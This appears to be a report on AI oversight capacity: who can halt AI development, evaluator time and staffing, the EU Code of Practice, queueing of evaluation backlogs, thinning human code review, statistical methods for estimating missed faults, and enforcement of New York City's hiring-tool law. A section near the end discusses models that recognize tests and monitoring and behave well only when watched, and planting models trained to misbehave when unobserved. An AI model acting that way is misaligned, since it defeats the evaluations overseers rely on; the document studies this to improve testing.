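*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four writers on AI governance, three of them from universities, argues that outside evaluators of most AI companies can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. It proposes a supervisor with the power to do so, introduced in three steps. Companies would first publish who holds which powers, then give the supervisor authority by contract, and finally governments would put the arrangement into law.

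They also offer a standard for judging any claim that someone can say no. The claim should be backed by a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has either used or tested. Without the last, in their words, it is "a claim, not a fact". OpenAI's 30-minute rule has a date and a number but still no publicly named person. It has been through one real incident, in which the stop came late.

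The case for an outsider is strongest where competition distorts the decision, because a regulator can impose the same delay on every company under its authority, so no domestic competitor gains from another's caution. In July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies, including Amodei, asked for something similar in an open letter, which says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". In November, Amodei went further and proposed a law that would let regulators block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

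Governments have already stopped AI models, though not under a law designed for it. In the early summer, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the US administration had imposed these restrictions "with few rules or transparency". Such stops can be effective, but companies cannot prepare for unpublished conditions, and the public cannot tell whether a decision was made for safety or as a political favour or punishment.

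Outsiders also know less about a model than the people who built it, so they will sometimes stop the wrong thing. A national regulator has no power over foreign companies. Governments buy AI systems and want domestic companies to win, which gives them reasons not to intervene. Supervision by contract avoids some of these problems, but a company that dislikes a supervisor's decisions may be able to let the contract lapse.

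It may therefore be better to separate the power to stop a run from the power to restart it. A company's staff can see an alert and stop a run within minutes, which no regulator could do. The decision to restart is less urgent and needs more independence, so a supervisor could first confirm that the company had met its own conditions, much as the European Central Bank does with banks. In October this would have required METR, Redwood or a public body to check OpenAI's repairs before training resumed. The pause might have lasted a few weeks instead of eleven days, and OpenAI would have had an incentive to make its repairs easy to verify.

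### Staff moved after the need arose

These pauses also created a lot of unplanned work. Anthropic moved about 150 staff to safety work in August, and in November it announced that more than 100 others would follow, including some senior technical team leaders. Mathur reports that the first group came mainly from the teams that train and run the models. They now work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

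Moving staff to safety work is a sensible response to a shortage, and the people who train a model often know where its safeguards are weak. But Anthropic took these staff off other work, and only after it needed them, so they were not spare capacity. Staff who move also cannot contribute fully from the first day. Suppose 100 people move for a six-week delay, or 600 person-weeks. If each needs two weeks to learn the new job, 400 are left. If training each person also takes an experienced colleague one day a week during those two weeks, that uses another 40, leaving a gain of 360.

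OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the inference it monitors. If a cluster is fully booked, staff can run only about 83 units of work with monitoring for every 100 they ran without it (100 ÷ 1.2), and some of the work they give up may be evaluation.

Reassigned staff can also be called back to their old teams. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January, those teams will want them just as the safety teams begin preparing to test the new model.

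## European rules on testing time and staff, and how much capacity is enough

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test its models for safety from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, which OpenAI was about to release.

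Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, in a statement that Outsource Accelerator also carried. OpenAI said automated testing had made its work more efficient. That may well be true, and a shorter test is not always worse, because software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight.

Two other complaints are harder to answer because faster software would not fix them. OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but reportedly did so only for older, less capable models. It also ran tests on "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model in development. A former employee called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested, but OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.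 If the critics are right, OpenAI's evidence on misuse was too limited, and some of its results applied to versions that customers never used.

METR said it tested o3 before its release "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software, and that more effort would probably produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A copy of the story in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* includes a later clarification that METR did not mean it had less time than for OpenAI's earlier model o1, so the remark is evidence that testing time was short but not that it was shrinking.

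The pressure has probably grown since. In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, the newsletter writer aidatumpoint quotes a 2026 memo in which OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that release cycles "have come down greatly".

### What the European code asks for

The EU's AI Act gives little detail on how much time or staff companies need to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. It describes what companies that sign it promise to do about large-scale risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

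Testing starts during development. Each company chooses its own trigger points, such as an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a new group of users, and runs light evaluations when it reaches them. If the results are worrying, it tests more widely or deeply. Whatever the results, it must complete a full assessment before release, and another whenever something seriously weakens its argument that the risks are acceptable, such as giving the model new tools. If the company plans such a change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change to customers. It must also send the Commission's AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a stronger one will follow within a month.

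Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text, including an appendix on what evaluators need:

| Resource | What signatories promise | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, for example at least 20 business days | The 20 days are an example, not a minimum |
| People | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the risk, shown for instance by a PhD or three years' relevant work | How many people |
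| Computing power | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats | How much |
| Access to the model | Adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | How much access to its internal workings |
| Outside evaluators | An independent evaluation with the same kinds of resources | Two exemptions |

Twenty business days is reasonable. It is close to the month that Anthropic once said a full evaluation and decision should ideally take, and far longer than the days reported for o3. It also includes time for design and analysis, which automation shortens less than it shortens test runs. But the time allowed means little unless the number of testers is also known. Two testers with 20 days have 40 working days between them, fewer than the 50 that ten testers have in five days.

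The appendix is useful partly because companies must report to the AI Office on the access and other resources that internal and outside evaluators received. The reports must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can therefore ask why a team had four days instead of 20. In 2025, reporters had to get such details from anonymous sources.

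Companies may skip the outside evaluation if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody qualified. The second exemption is understandable, since few organizations can do this work, but it lets a company benefit from a shortage it could help end by paying for evaluations. The drafters partly address this by requiring companies that use the exemption to treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

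After release, companies have to monitor their models and give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to them, again including the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. These rights would be valuable to a researcher who suspects that a company tested a model too quickly.

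### What is binding, and who checks

The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Samwald and colleagues say that even following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office has been able to enforce these parts of the Act with fines only since August 2026, so there has been little time to settle what words such as "adequate" mean.

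The code also requires a company's management to make sure that the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. For oversight, the drafters accept as sufficient an executive who monitors risk management and does not also run research or product development. According to aidatumpoint, OpenAI's 2026 reorganization put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. That looks hard to reconcile with the arrangement the drafters describe, but OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to somebody else, and companies may meet the oversight requirement in other ways.

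The AI Office needs capacity too. When the code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs who had led the drafting called for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They had found its staff exceptional but few, and always working to urgent deadlines. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. But under the Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission changes it, its officials could have hundreds of reports to read, each with claims about testing that take an expert days to check.

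### Why a fully booked team falls behind

A team that carried out twelve 20-day evaluations a year, one after another, would be busy on 240 of about 250 working days. With so little spare time, there would be long delays as soon as requests stopped arriving on schedule.

Suppose a firm's evaluation team can finish 10 smaller evaluations a month on average, and requests arrive at random. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the average time in months from a request to a finished evaluation is

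1 ÷ (10 − requests per month).

At 8 requests a month, the average request takes half a month to complete. At 9 it takes a month, and at 9.5 it takes two months. At 10 or more there is no stable average, because the backlog grows without limit. The work itself takes a tenth of a month, or about three days, and the rest of the time is spent waiting.

The delay comes from irregular arrivals. If one request came exactly every three days and each took exactly three days, nobody would wait. When requests arrive at random, testers run out of work in some weeks and get too much in others. They can't use the quiet weeks to evaluate systems that nobody has submitted yet, so they need free time after each busy spell to clear the backlog. A team with 9.5 requests a month has very little free time.

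The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that evaluation lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short evaluations and a few very long ones. It also assumes that the team handles one evaluation at a time, in order of arrival, and that nobody withdraws a request.

These numbers depend a good deal on the assumptions. If every evaluation took exactly three days, the average time at 9.5 requests a month would drop from two months to just over one, which is a reason to standardize tests. Delays grow when requests arrive in bunches. A bank that uses one language model for 40 purposes needs 40 new validations when the vendor replaces the model. If its validators can finish 10 validations a month and already receive 8 requests, they can do only two of the extra validations each month and will need about 20 months to catch up. With 6 ordinary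 requests a month, they would need about 10 months.

The formula gives a long-run average, and a team that starts with no backlog and takes on 9.5 requests a month would take years to approach the two-month figure. A manager who raises the load from 8 to 9.5 will therefore see little harm at first and may conclude that the team had been underused.

The least realistic assumption is that evaluations stay equally thorough as the queue grows. A team under pressure can cut a three-day test to one day, and the backlog disappears from the figures. Anyone who tracks a backlog should also track how many hours testers spend on each evaluation. A drop in hours may mean better tools or shallower tests, and someone has to look at a few evaluations to find out which.

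### A stop rule for the backlog

The firm could decide in advance to hold new releases whenever it has 10 evaluations open, counting the one in progress and those waiting. In the simplest version of this model, a held release never joins the queue, because its developers drop it or merge it into a later one.

| Requests per month | Average time without the rule | Average time with the rule | Share of releases held |
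|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 months | 0.4 months | 2% |
| 9 | 1 month | 0.5 months | 5% |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 0.5 months | 7% |
| 12 | Grows without limit | 0.7 months | 19% |

At 9.5 requests a month, the firm holds back about one release in 14, and results for the others arrive in two weeks instead of two months. At 12 requests a month, the team cannot keep up whatever the firm does, and the firm holds back nearly one release in five under the rule.

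The rule does not add any testing capacity, but it shifts the burden of the shortage from users to product managers. Without it, managers are likely to shorten tests or release systems while waiting for testing. Product managers usually have more influence over the budget than users do, so they may well be the testers' best allies in asking for more staff.

The benefit depends on developers dropping or merging the held releases. If they keep finished products waiting until a place becomes free, the firm has a second queue that nobody counts. The firm also needs an exception for urgent repairs, so that security fixes don't wait behind new features. It should define that exception narrowly in advance, or developers will start to describe ordinary releases as repairs. A rule about releases also doesn't reduce extra work from systems already in use, such as the bank's 40 validations. The bank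 would need a separate rule to limit or suspend the least important uses.

### What spare capacity costs

The other remedy is to hire more testers. At 9.5 requests a month, raising the team's capacity by 15%, from 10 evaluations a month to 11.5, would cut the average time from two months to half a month, since 1 ÷ (11.5 − 9.5) = 0.5.

If the original team costs $5 million a year and costs rise in proportion to capacity, the extra capacity costs $750,000 a year. The firm requests 114 evaluations a year and would get each one a month and a half sooner, which saves 171 months of delay at about $4,400 for each month. A company with a profitable product would pay that to release it a month earlier. The expense may be harder to justify for an internal tool that saves a few employees an hour a week, although a late evaluation also creates a safety risk if people are already using the system.

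About 17% of the time, the larger team would have no requests to work on. Managers can fill that time with work that testers can drop at short notice, such as designing new tests or reading old test records. They should not promise it to another project with its own deadline, because the testers would then not be free for urgent requests. A firm can also run low-priority jobs on reserved machines and stop them when an urgent evaluation arrives. Borrowing staff after an incident, as Anthropic did in 2026, is worse than keeping spare capacity.

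Firms can also finish evaluations sooner with the same testers by pooling them. Suppose two departments each have a team that can finish 5 evaluations a month, and each receives 4.75 requests a month. The average time from request to finished evaluation is 1 ÷ (5 − 4.75), or four months. If the departments combine their teams into one that works twice as fast, the average falls to two months, because testers in one department are no longer idle while the other has a backlog. This helps explain why hospital systems with shared analysts test more than independent hospitals. But pooling has limits, because a specialist in biological weapons can't take over a test of hacking ability.

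### A company that doubled its output

Even a team with plenty of computing power needs people to read its results, and they can't read faster when software produces more. The best measurements of this problem come from programming, where a colleague normally reviews each proposed change (a pull request) before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within twelve months. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI tools at different times, the researchers could measure how each person's output changed after starting and subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.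 The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and his colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI, because some of it was common to everyone. Their main estimate of AI's effect is 1.46 times the earlier output. Much of the increase seems to have been real work, since the changes got larger and the share of very small ones fell.

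The number of people reviewing the changes grew too, but not by enough. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company filled the gap mainly with software:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
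| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it later had about 310, so the percentages understate the change. The number without any human review rose from 11 to about 99, and the number without a written human comment rose from 61 to about 245. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Three a month may therefore be about as many changes as people at this company could review carefully alongside their other work.

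These review figures cover one company over time, with no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the decline AI caused. But it is hard to think of another explanation for most of the decline.

### What flat revert rates do not prove

A sceptic could argue that the lost reviews were worth little. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the reviews had been catching many serious faults, losing them should have let more faults through and led to more reverts.

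He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but it is much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. The merge rate can't show much, because a lenient reviewer approves bad changes as readily as good ones. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy, so the count misses undiscovered security holes and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. A growing number of pull requests also lowers the share of reverts. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, but total pull requests per developer rose faster.

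Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times the earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have used their extra speed to fix old bugs, or AI-written code may have contained more new ones. The researchers did not have the records of reported bugs that could distinguish between these explanations.

### Is human review declining elsewhere?

The wider evidence is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that share barely changed after early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among developers who run many AI agents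 at once, the rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout. Even in early 2024, colleagues reviewed only about half of these developers' changes, so the agents explain only part of the low rate.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five AI agents it examined drew more comments than changes written by people. The paper interprets this as closer attention from reviewers, though a long discussion may also mean the change was confusing or poor.

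These results suggest that reviewers don't automatically stop paying attention when AI wrote the work. Scrutiny declines most clearly where the amount of work per person rises fastest, and a firm can control that amount.

### Limits for reviewers

A firm can base its review limit on how long a careful review takes. If a reviewer has 10 hours a week to read evaluation reports and each takes two hours to read properly, the limit is five reports a week. If eight arrive, three should wait and count towards the backlog that triggers the stop rule. Without a limit, the reviewer might spend only 75 minutes on each report, and the rushed approvals would look the same in the record as careful ones.

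Such approvals can be worse than no review because other people rely on them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They argue that organizations must assign oversight to particular people, train them and give them time for it. Kasneci and Kasneci argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (2026) that reviewers also need evidence and authority. Both papers are conceptual and do not measure how common the problem is, but the doubling of silent approvals per reviewer fits their description.

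It is harder to tell from the records whether a particular approval was careless. A simple change may not need a comment, and requiring one for every approval will produce a lot of comments saying "looks good". Kasneci and Kasneci propose that people who act on an AI system's output justify the decision in their own words. That should slow down careless approvals at first, but a busy reviewer could soon have a chatbot write the justification.

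A better check is to give a random sample of approved reports to a second reviewer who has plenty of time and hasn't seen the first verdict. If the second reviewer finds serious faults in 10 of 50 reports, the load is too high or the reviewers lack the skill. The firm can also plant known errors and count how many its reviewers catch.

Automated review can take over some of the routine work, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied. It makes sense for people to review the cases where a mistake would do the most harm and for software to check the rest. But software that runs on the same model as the system it reviews may share that system's blind spots, so people should still read a sample of what it approves.

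Reviewers who have reached the weekly limit should also be able to mark a report "not reviewed", instead of approving or rejecting it, and send it back without penalty. The firm would then treat that system as lacking current evidence, and whoever wants to release it would have to wait or ask for a waiver.

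## Estimating what the evaluations missed

A firm whose reviewers have enough time and no backlog still doesn't know how many faults they miss. It usually reports counts of activity, such as tests run, systems reviewed and approvals signed. Two firms that each run 10,000 tests and find 40 faults would report the same figures to their boards, even if one firm's systems contained 45 faults and the other's contained 400. The first firm's testers would have found 89% of the faults, and the second's 10%.

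*STAR* (2024), a paper on red teaming language models, warns that running more attacks costs money without guaranteeing wider coverage, since several testers may exploit the same weakness. Counting AI systems doesn't show how many were left out, either. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, and City & State (2026) quotes a spokesman who responded to a state report on the subject by pointing to a "record number of algorithmic tools documented". The record could mean that agencies report more fully or just that they use more tools. Even the firm that could claim coverage of 95% or 42% wouldn't know what the tests it ran had missed.

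To judge whether its testing is adequate, a firm needs to know how many faults exist, but nobody can observe that number directly. The firm can estimate it in several ways, each of which relies on assumptions that may be false. The figures for firms in the examples below are invented.

### Faults found after release

The simplest estimate uses escapes, the faults that come to light only after release. The escape share is

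escapes ÷ (faults found before release + escapes).

If testers find 80 faults before release and another 20 are discovered in the next six months, the escape share is 20%. A firm can calculate this from records it probably already has.

Worse monitoring makes the figure look better. If the firm notices only 5 of the 20 escapes, its escape share drops to 5 ÷ 85, or 6%, although its testing is the same and its users are worse off. When it improves its monitoring, the share rises back towards 20%, and a manager with a target for escapes will appear to have failed. A low share is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that monitoring works. The firm can get this evidence by having people read a random sample of conversations in full and count how many of the failures they find had already triggered an alert.

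Monitoring can also leave out a whole group of users. For months, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations, and The Next Web reports that the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. A count of faults that the evaluations missed would have left out any in those conversations.

Users have had little time to find the faults in a version released last week, so it makes sense to compare versions after the same number of uses. The firm should also calculate a separate share for severe faults, because otherwise a clumsy sentence counts as much as dangerous medical advice. Severe faults are few, so this share will be erratic. If a firm has three in a year and the evaluations missed one of them, a fourth that they also missed raises the share from 33% to 50%.

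### Planted faults

A firm can estimate how many faults its testers missed, without waiting for users to find them, by planting some faults itself and counting how many the testers catch. If the testers find 35 of 50 planted faults without being told where they are, their detection rate is 70%. If they also find 28 real faults, the system probably had about 28 ÷ 0.7 = 40 real faults, of which about 12 remain.

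With only 50 planted faults, the 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 83%. That uncertainty alone means the number of real faults could be between about 34 and 49.

Whether the planted faults resemble the real ones matters more than the margin of error. People plant the faults they can think of, and testers are likely to think of the same ones. If real faults are half as likely to be found as planted ones, the testers found only 35% of them, which means the system had 80 real faults and 52 remain instead of 12. Planting more faults of the same kind would narrow the margin of error but would not fix this problem.

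Real faults that testers have missed before are better to plant than invented ones. A company that has withdrawn a flawed model can keep a copy and include it in a later round of tests without telling the testers. It can also ask someone outside the evaluation team to design the faults. In either case, whoever plants the faults needs an exact list of them, so that none reaches customers.

What to plant depends on which part of the process the firm wants to check. Planting errors in evaluation reports tests only the people who read the reports. The firm can test the evaluations themselves by training a model to misbehave and checking whether the evaluations detect it. It can test whether safeguards reach every user by creating a dummy account with the safeguards switched off and seeing how long it takes anyone to notice. This last check might have caught the contractor problem at Anthropic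 if someone had tried it on a contractor account.

Anthropic has tested its alignment assessments on models it deliberately made misaligned, "though not as extensively as we had intended", according to its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of safety goals that the company has completed or changed. Such tests can show that an assessment misses a known problem. It is harder to use them to estimate how often an assessment would catch misalignment in real models, because a model trained to misbehave may be much easier or harder to catch than one that became misaligned by accident.

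### Two independent searches

A firm can avoid the likeness problem by using only real faults and having two teams look for them separately. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Say the first team finds 40 faults, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the faults there are, its own 30 finds imply a total of 100. In general, the estimate is

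first team's finds × second team's finds ÷ finds in common = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different faults, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain unfound. The overlap of 12 is small, so the estimate is imprecise, and the usual approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130 faults in all. The firm can be fairly sure that some faults remain, but the number could be anywhere from about 7 to about 70.

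The estimate depends on the searches being independent. Teams with the same training and tools will find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. In the extreme case, the system has another 60 faults that neither team could find. These would not change either list or the overlap, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true total is 160.

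AI testers are likely to share blind spots. *STAR* describes how testers with open-ended instructions drift towards familiar or easily exploitable weaknesses, more so if they are rewarded for finding harms that are easy to identify. Their attacks also reflect their own experience, so testers with similar backgrounds will tend to miss the same problems. A firm can reduce this overlap by choosing a second team that comes from another profession or country, or that uses different software.

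The estimate can also be too high. If the first team concentrates on security and the second on discrimination, they will find few of the same faults even if both are thorough. If they have 4 faults in common instead of 12, the same formula gives an estimate of 300 faults. Both teams therefore need to search the whole system, which takes more work than dividing it between them.

In October 2026, Anthropic compared its internal red-teaming with its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, and judged the internal findings more substantial. It did not report how many findings the two had in common.

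Anthropic has also tried a second review of its training data, looking for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, the company's published description of how the model should behave. The review found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later run on a sample of the data flagged nothing.

Those results are mildly reassuring. If the second review found several problems and the first had already caught them all, the formula would suggest that few remain. But if the second review finds nothing, as in the later run, there is no overlap to measure and the formula gives no estimate. The data may be clean, or the review may have missed its problems. Anthropic designed the review to find problems that Claude can detect, so it would miss any that Claude can't. Planting a few bad examples in the data would help show which is true.

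### When no test fails

A system that passes every test may still fail sometimes, but testers can estimate an upper bound on its failure rate. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 random trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so after 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound.

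A rate of 0.1% sounds small, but at a million uses a day it would mean 1,000 failures every day:

| Random trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may well be zero. Whether a bound is low enough depends on the failure. A firm might tolerate a thousand badly formatted tables a day, but not a thousand wrong drug doses. For the most severe failures, most firms couldn't run enough random trials to get the bound low enough, so they need other grounds for confidence, such as a safeguard that works even when the model fails.

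The bound applies to real use only if the trials are a random sample of real use, and a typical benchmark isn't one. The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 trials are really 300 conversations with ten messages each, and a conversation tends to go well or badly as a whole, they may provide little more information than 300 independent trials. Finally, the grader has to recognize failures. If the grader notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

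An overall bound can also hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose 1% of uses come from people in a mental health crisis. A random sample of 3,000 uses includes about 30 of theirs. Even if none of those 30 trials fails, the bound on the group's failure rate is about 10%. At a million uses a day, 10,000 come from this group, and all 1,000 daily failures that the overall bound allows could be among them. The remedy is to sample the group separately, with as many trials as its risks justify.

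### Models that recognize tests

The upper bound also holds only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. That is doubtful for models that can detect when they are being evaluated, and Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour among the things that are hard to monitor.

If a model recognizes 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 300 of the 3,000 trials are informative. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to 1%, or from 1,000 possible failures a day to 10,000. If the model recognizes every test, the trials give no bound. Evaluators rarely know what share of the tests a model recognizes, so they can't simply correct for it. More tests of the same kind add information only when the model doesn't recognize them.

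A model that behaves well when it believes it is being tested also makes the other estimates less accurate. Two teams that test such a model will miss the same faults, so the estimated total will be too low. Planted faults will give too high a detection rate if they appear in every test while the real ones appear only when the model believes nobody is testing it. An evaluator could instead plant a fault that is hidden in the same way, by training a model to misbehave only when it sees no signs of a test.

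The escape share is the most reliable of these measures when a model behaves well in tests and badly in use, because the additional escapes raise the share. This works only if monitoring catches the bad behaviour, and a model that can recognize a test may also learn to recognize when it is being monitored.

Firms can look for the problem by comparing test results with a random sample of real use. A model might have no failures in 3,000 tests and 12 failures in 3,000 real conversations. If the true failure rates were equal, each failure would be equally likely to occur in either set, and the chance of all 12 occurring in real use would be 1 in 4,096. The tests and real use clearly differ in some way, though users may only be asking harder questions. To find out, evaluators can replay the same 3,000 real conversations in the test environment. If the failures disappear there, the questions can't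 be the reason, and it becomes much more likely that the model recognizes when it is being tested.

### Recounting what exists

All these methods start from systems that the firm knows about. To estimate how many it has overlooked, it can search a small part of the organization from scratch. Suppose a firm's inventory lists 100 AI systems. Auditors visit a random sample of departments, look through purchase records and ask staff what they use. They find 24 systems, of which 18 are in the inventory. The inventory is therefore about 75% complete, and the firm probably has about 133 systems (100 ÷ 0.75). A random sample of offices would have let the Government Accountability Office estimate how many AI tools were missing from the tax agency's list.

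A recount is harder when organizations decide for themselves whether they belong on the list. The best-documented case is New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023 and enforced by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers in the city may not use an automated tool to make hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit and they give the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish the results.

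The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer could therefore need an audit while another using identical software would not.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an attempt to find out how many employers complied. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and for the notices that tell applicants about a tool. They searched as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or restaurants.

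The 18 employers with reports are 5% of the 391, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers. The rate would be 90% if 20 did and 9% if 200 did. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might have commissioned an audit and kept the results private. The paper calls this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

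The researchers also emailed employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two sent audit reports that the students had not found. If the employers that didn't reply had unfound reports at the same rate, the search missed nearly 30 reports. Employers with a report were probably more willing to reply, so the true number is likely to be smaller.

Counting published audits again doesn't reveal the audits that employers never publish. Before the main study, the researchers had collected 19 reports, and civil society groups later assembled largely the same collection. The large overlap suggests that few public reports were missing, but neither search looked for private ones. A later count by Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits up to November 2024. It found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies.

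The published audits probably also show less bias than the unpublished ones. They usually give an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. US regulators often look more closely when the ratio falls below 0.8. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the Cornell study were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers with poor results have good reason not to publish them, because doing so could help someone sue. An estimate of bias in hiring software based on the public reports would therefore be far too low.

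### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law up to June 2025. DCWP had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

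If all 17 potential violations the auditors identified are real, DCWP found at most one in 17, or 6%. DCWP has declined to investigate all of them fully, so nobody knows how many are real. Even if only four are, DCWP found no more than a quarter. It had a workbook for such investigations and could ask the city's technology office for help, but DLA Piper reports that it used neither for these reviews.

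DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. But Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made. The sample therefore excluded employers that had posted nothing. This weakens DCWP's reply, because the 32 reviews are evidence about the quality of published audits but can't show how many employers ignored the law.

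Complaints were also weak evidence. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, a simple form of planted fault. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. DCWP received very few real complaints during the audit period, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

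Lost calls can't fully explain why there were so few complaints. If only a quarter got through, the real number was about four times as high, which is still small. A more likely reason is that few applicants know that software has ranked them, or whether the law covers it. The auditors recommended that DCWP find out why people so rarely complain, and the department declined.

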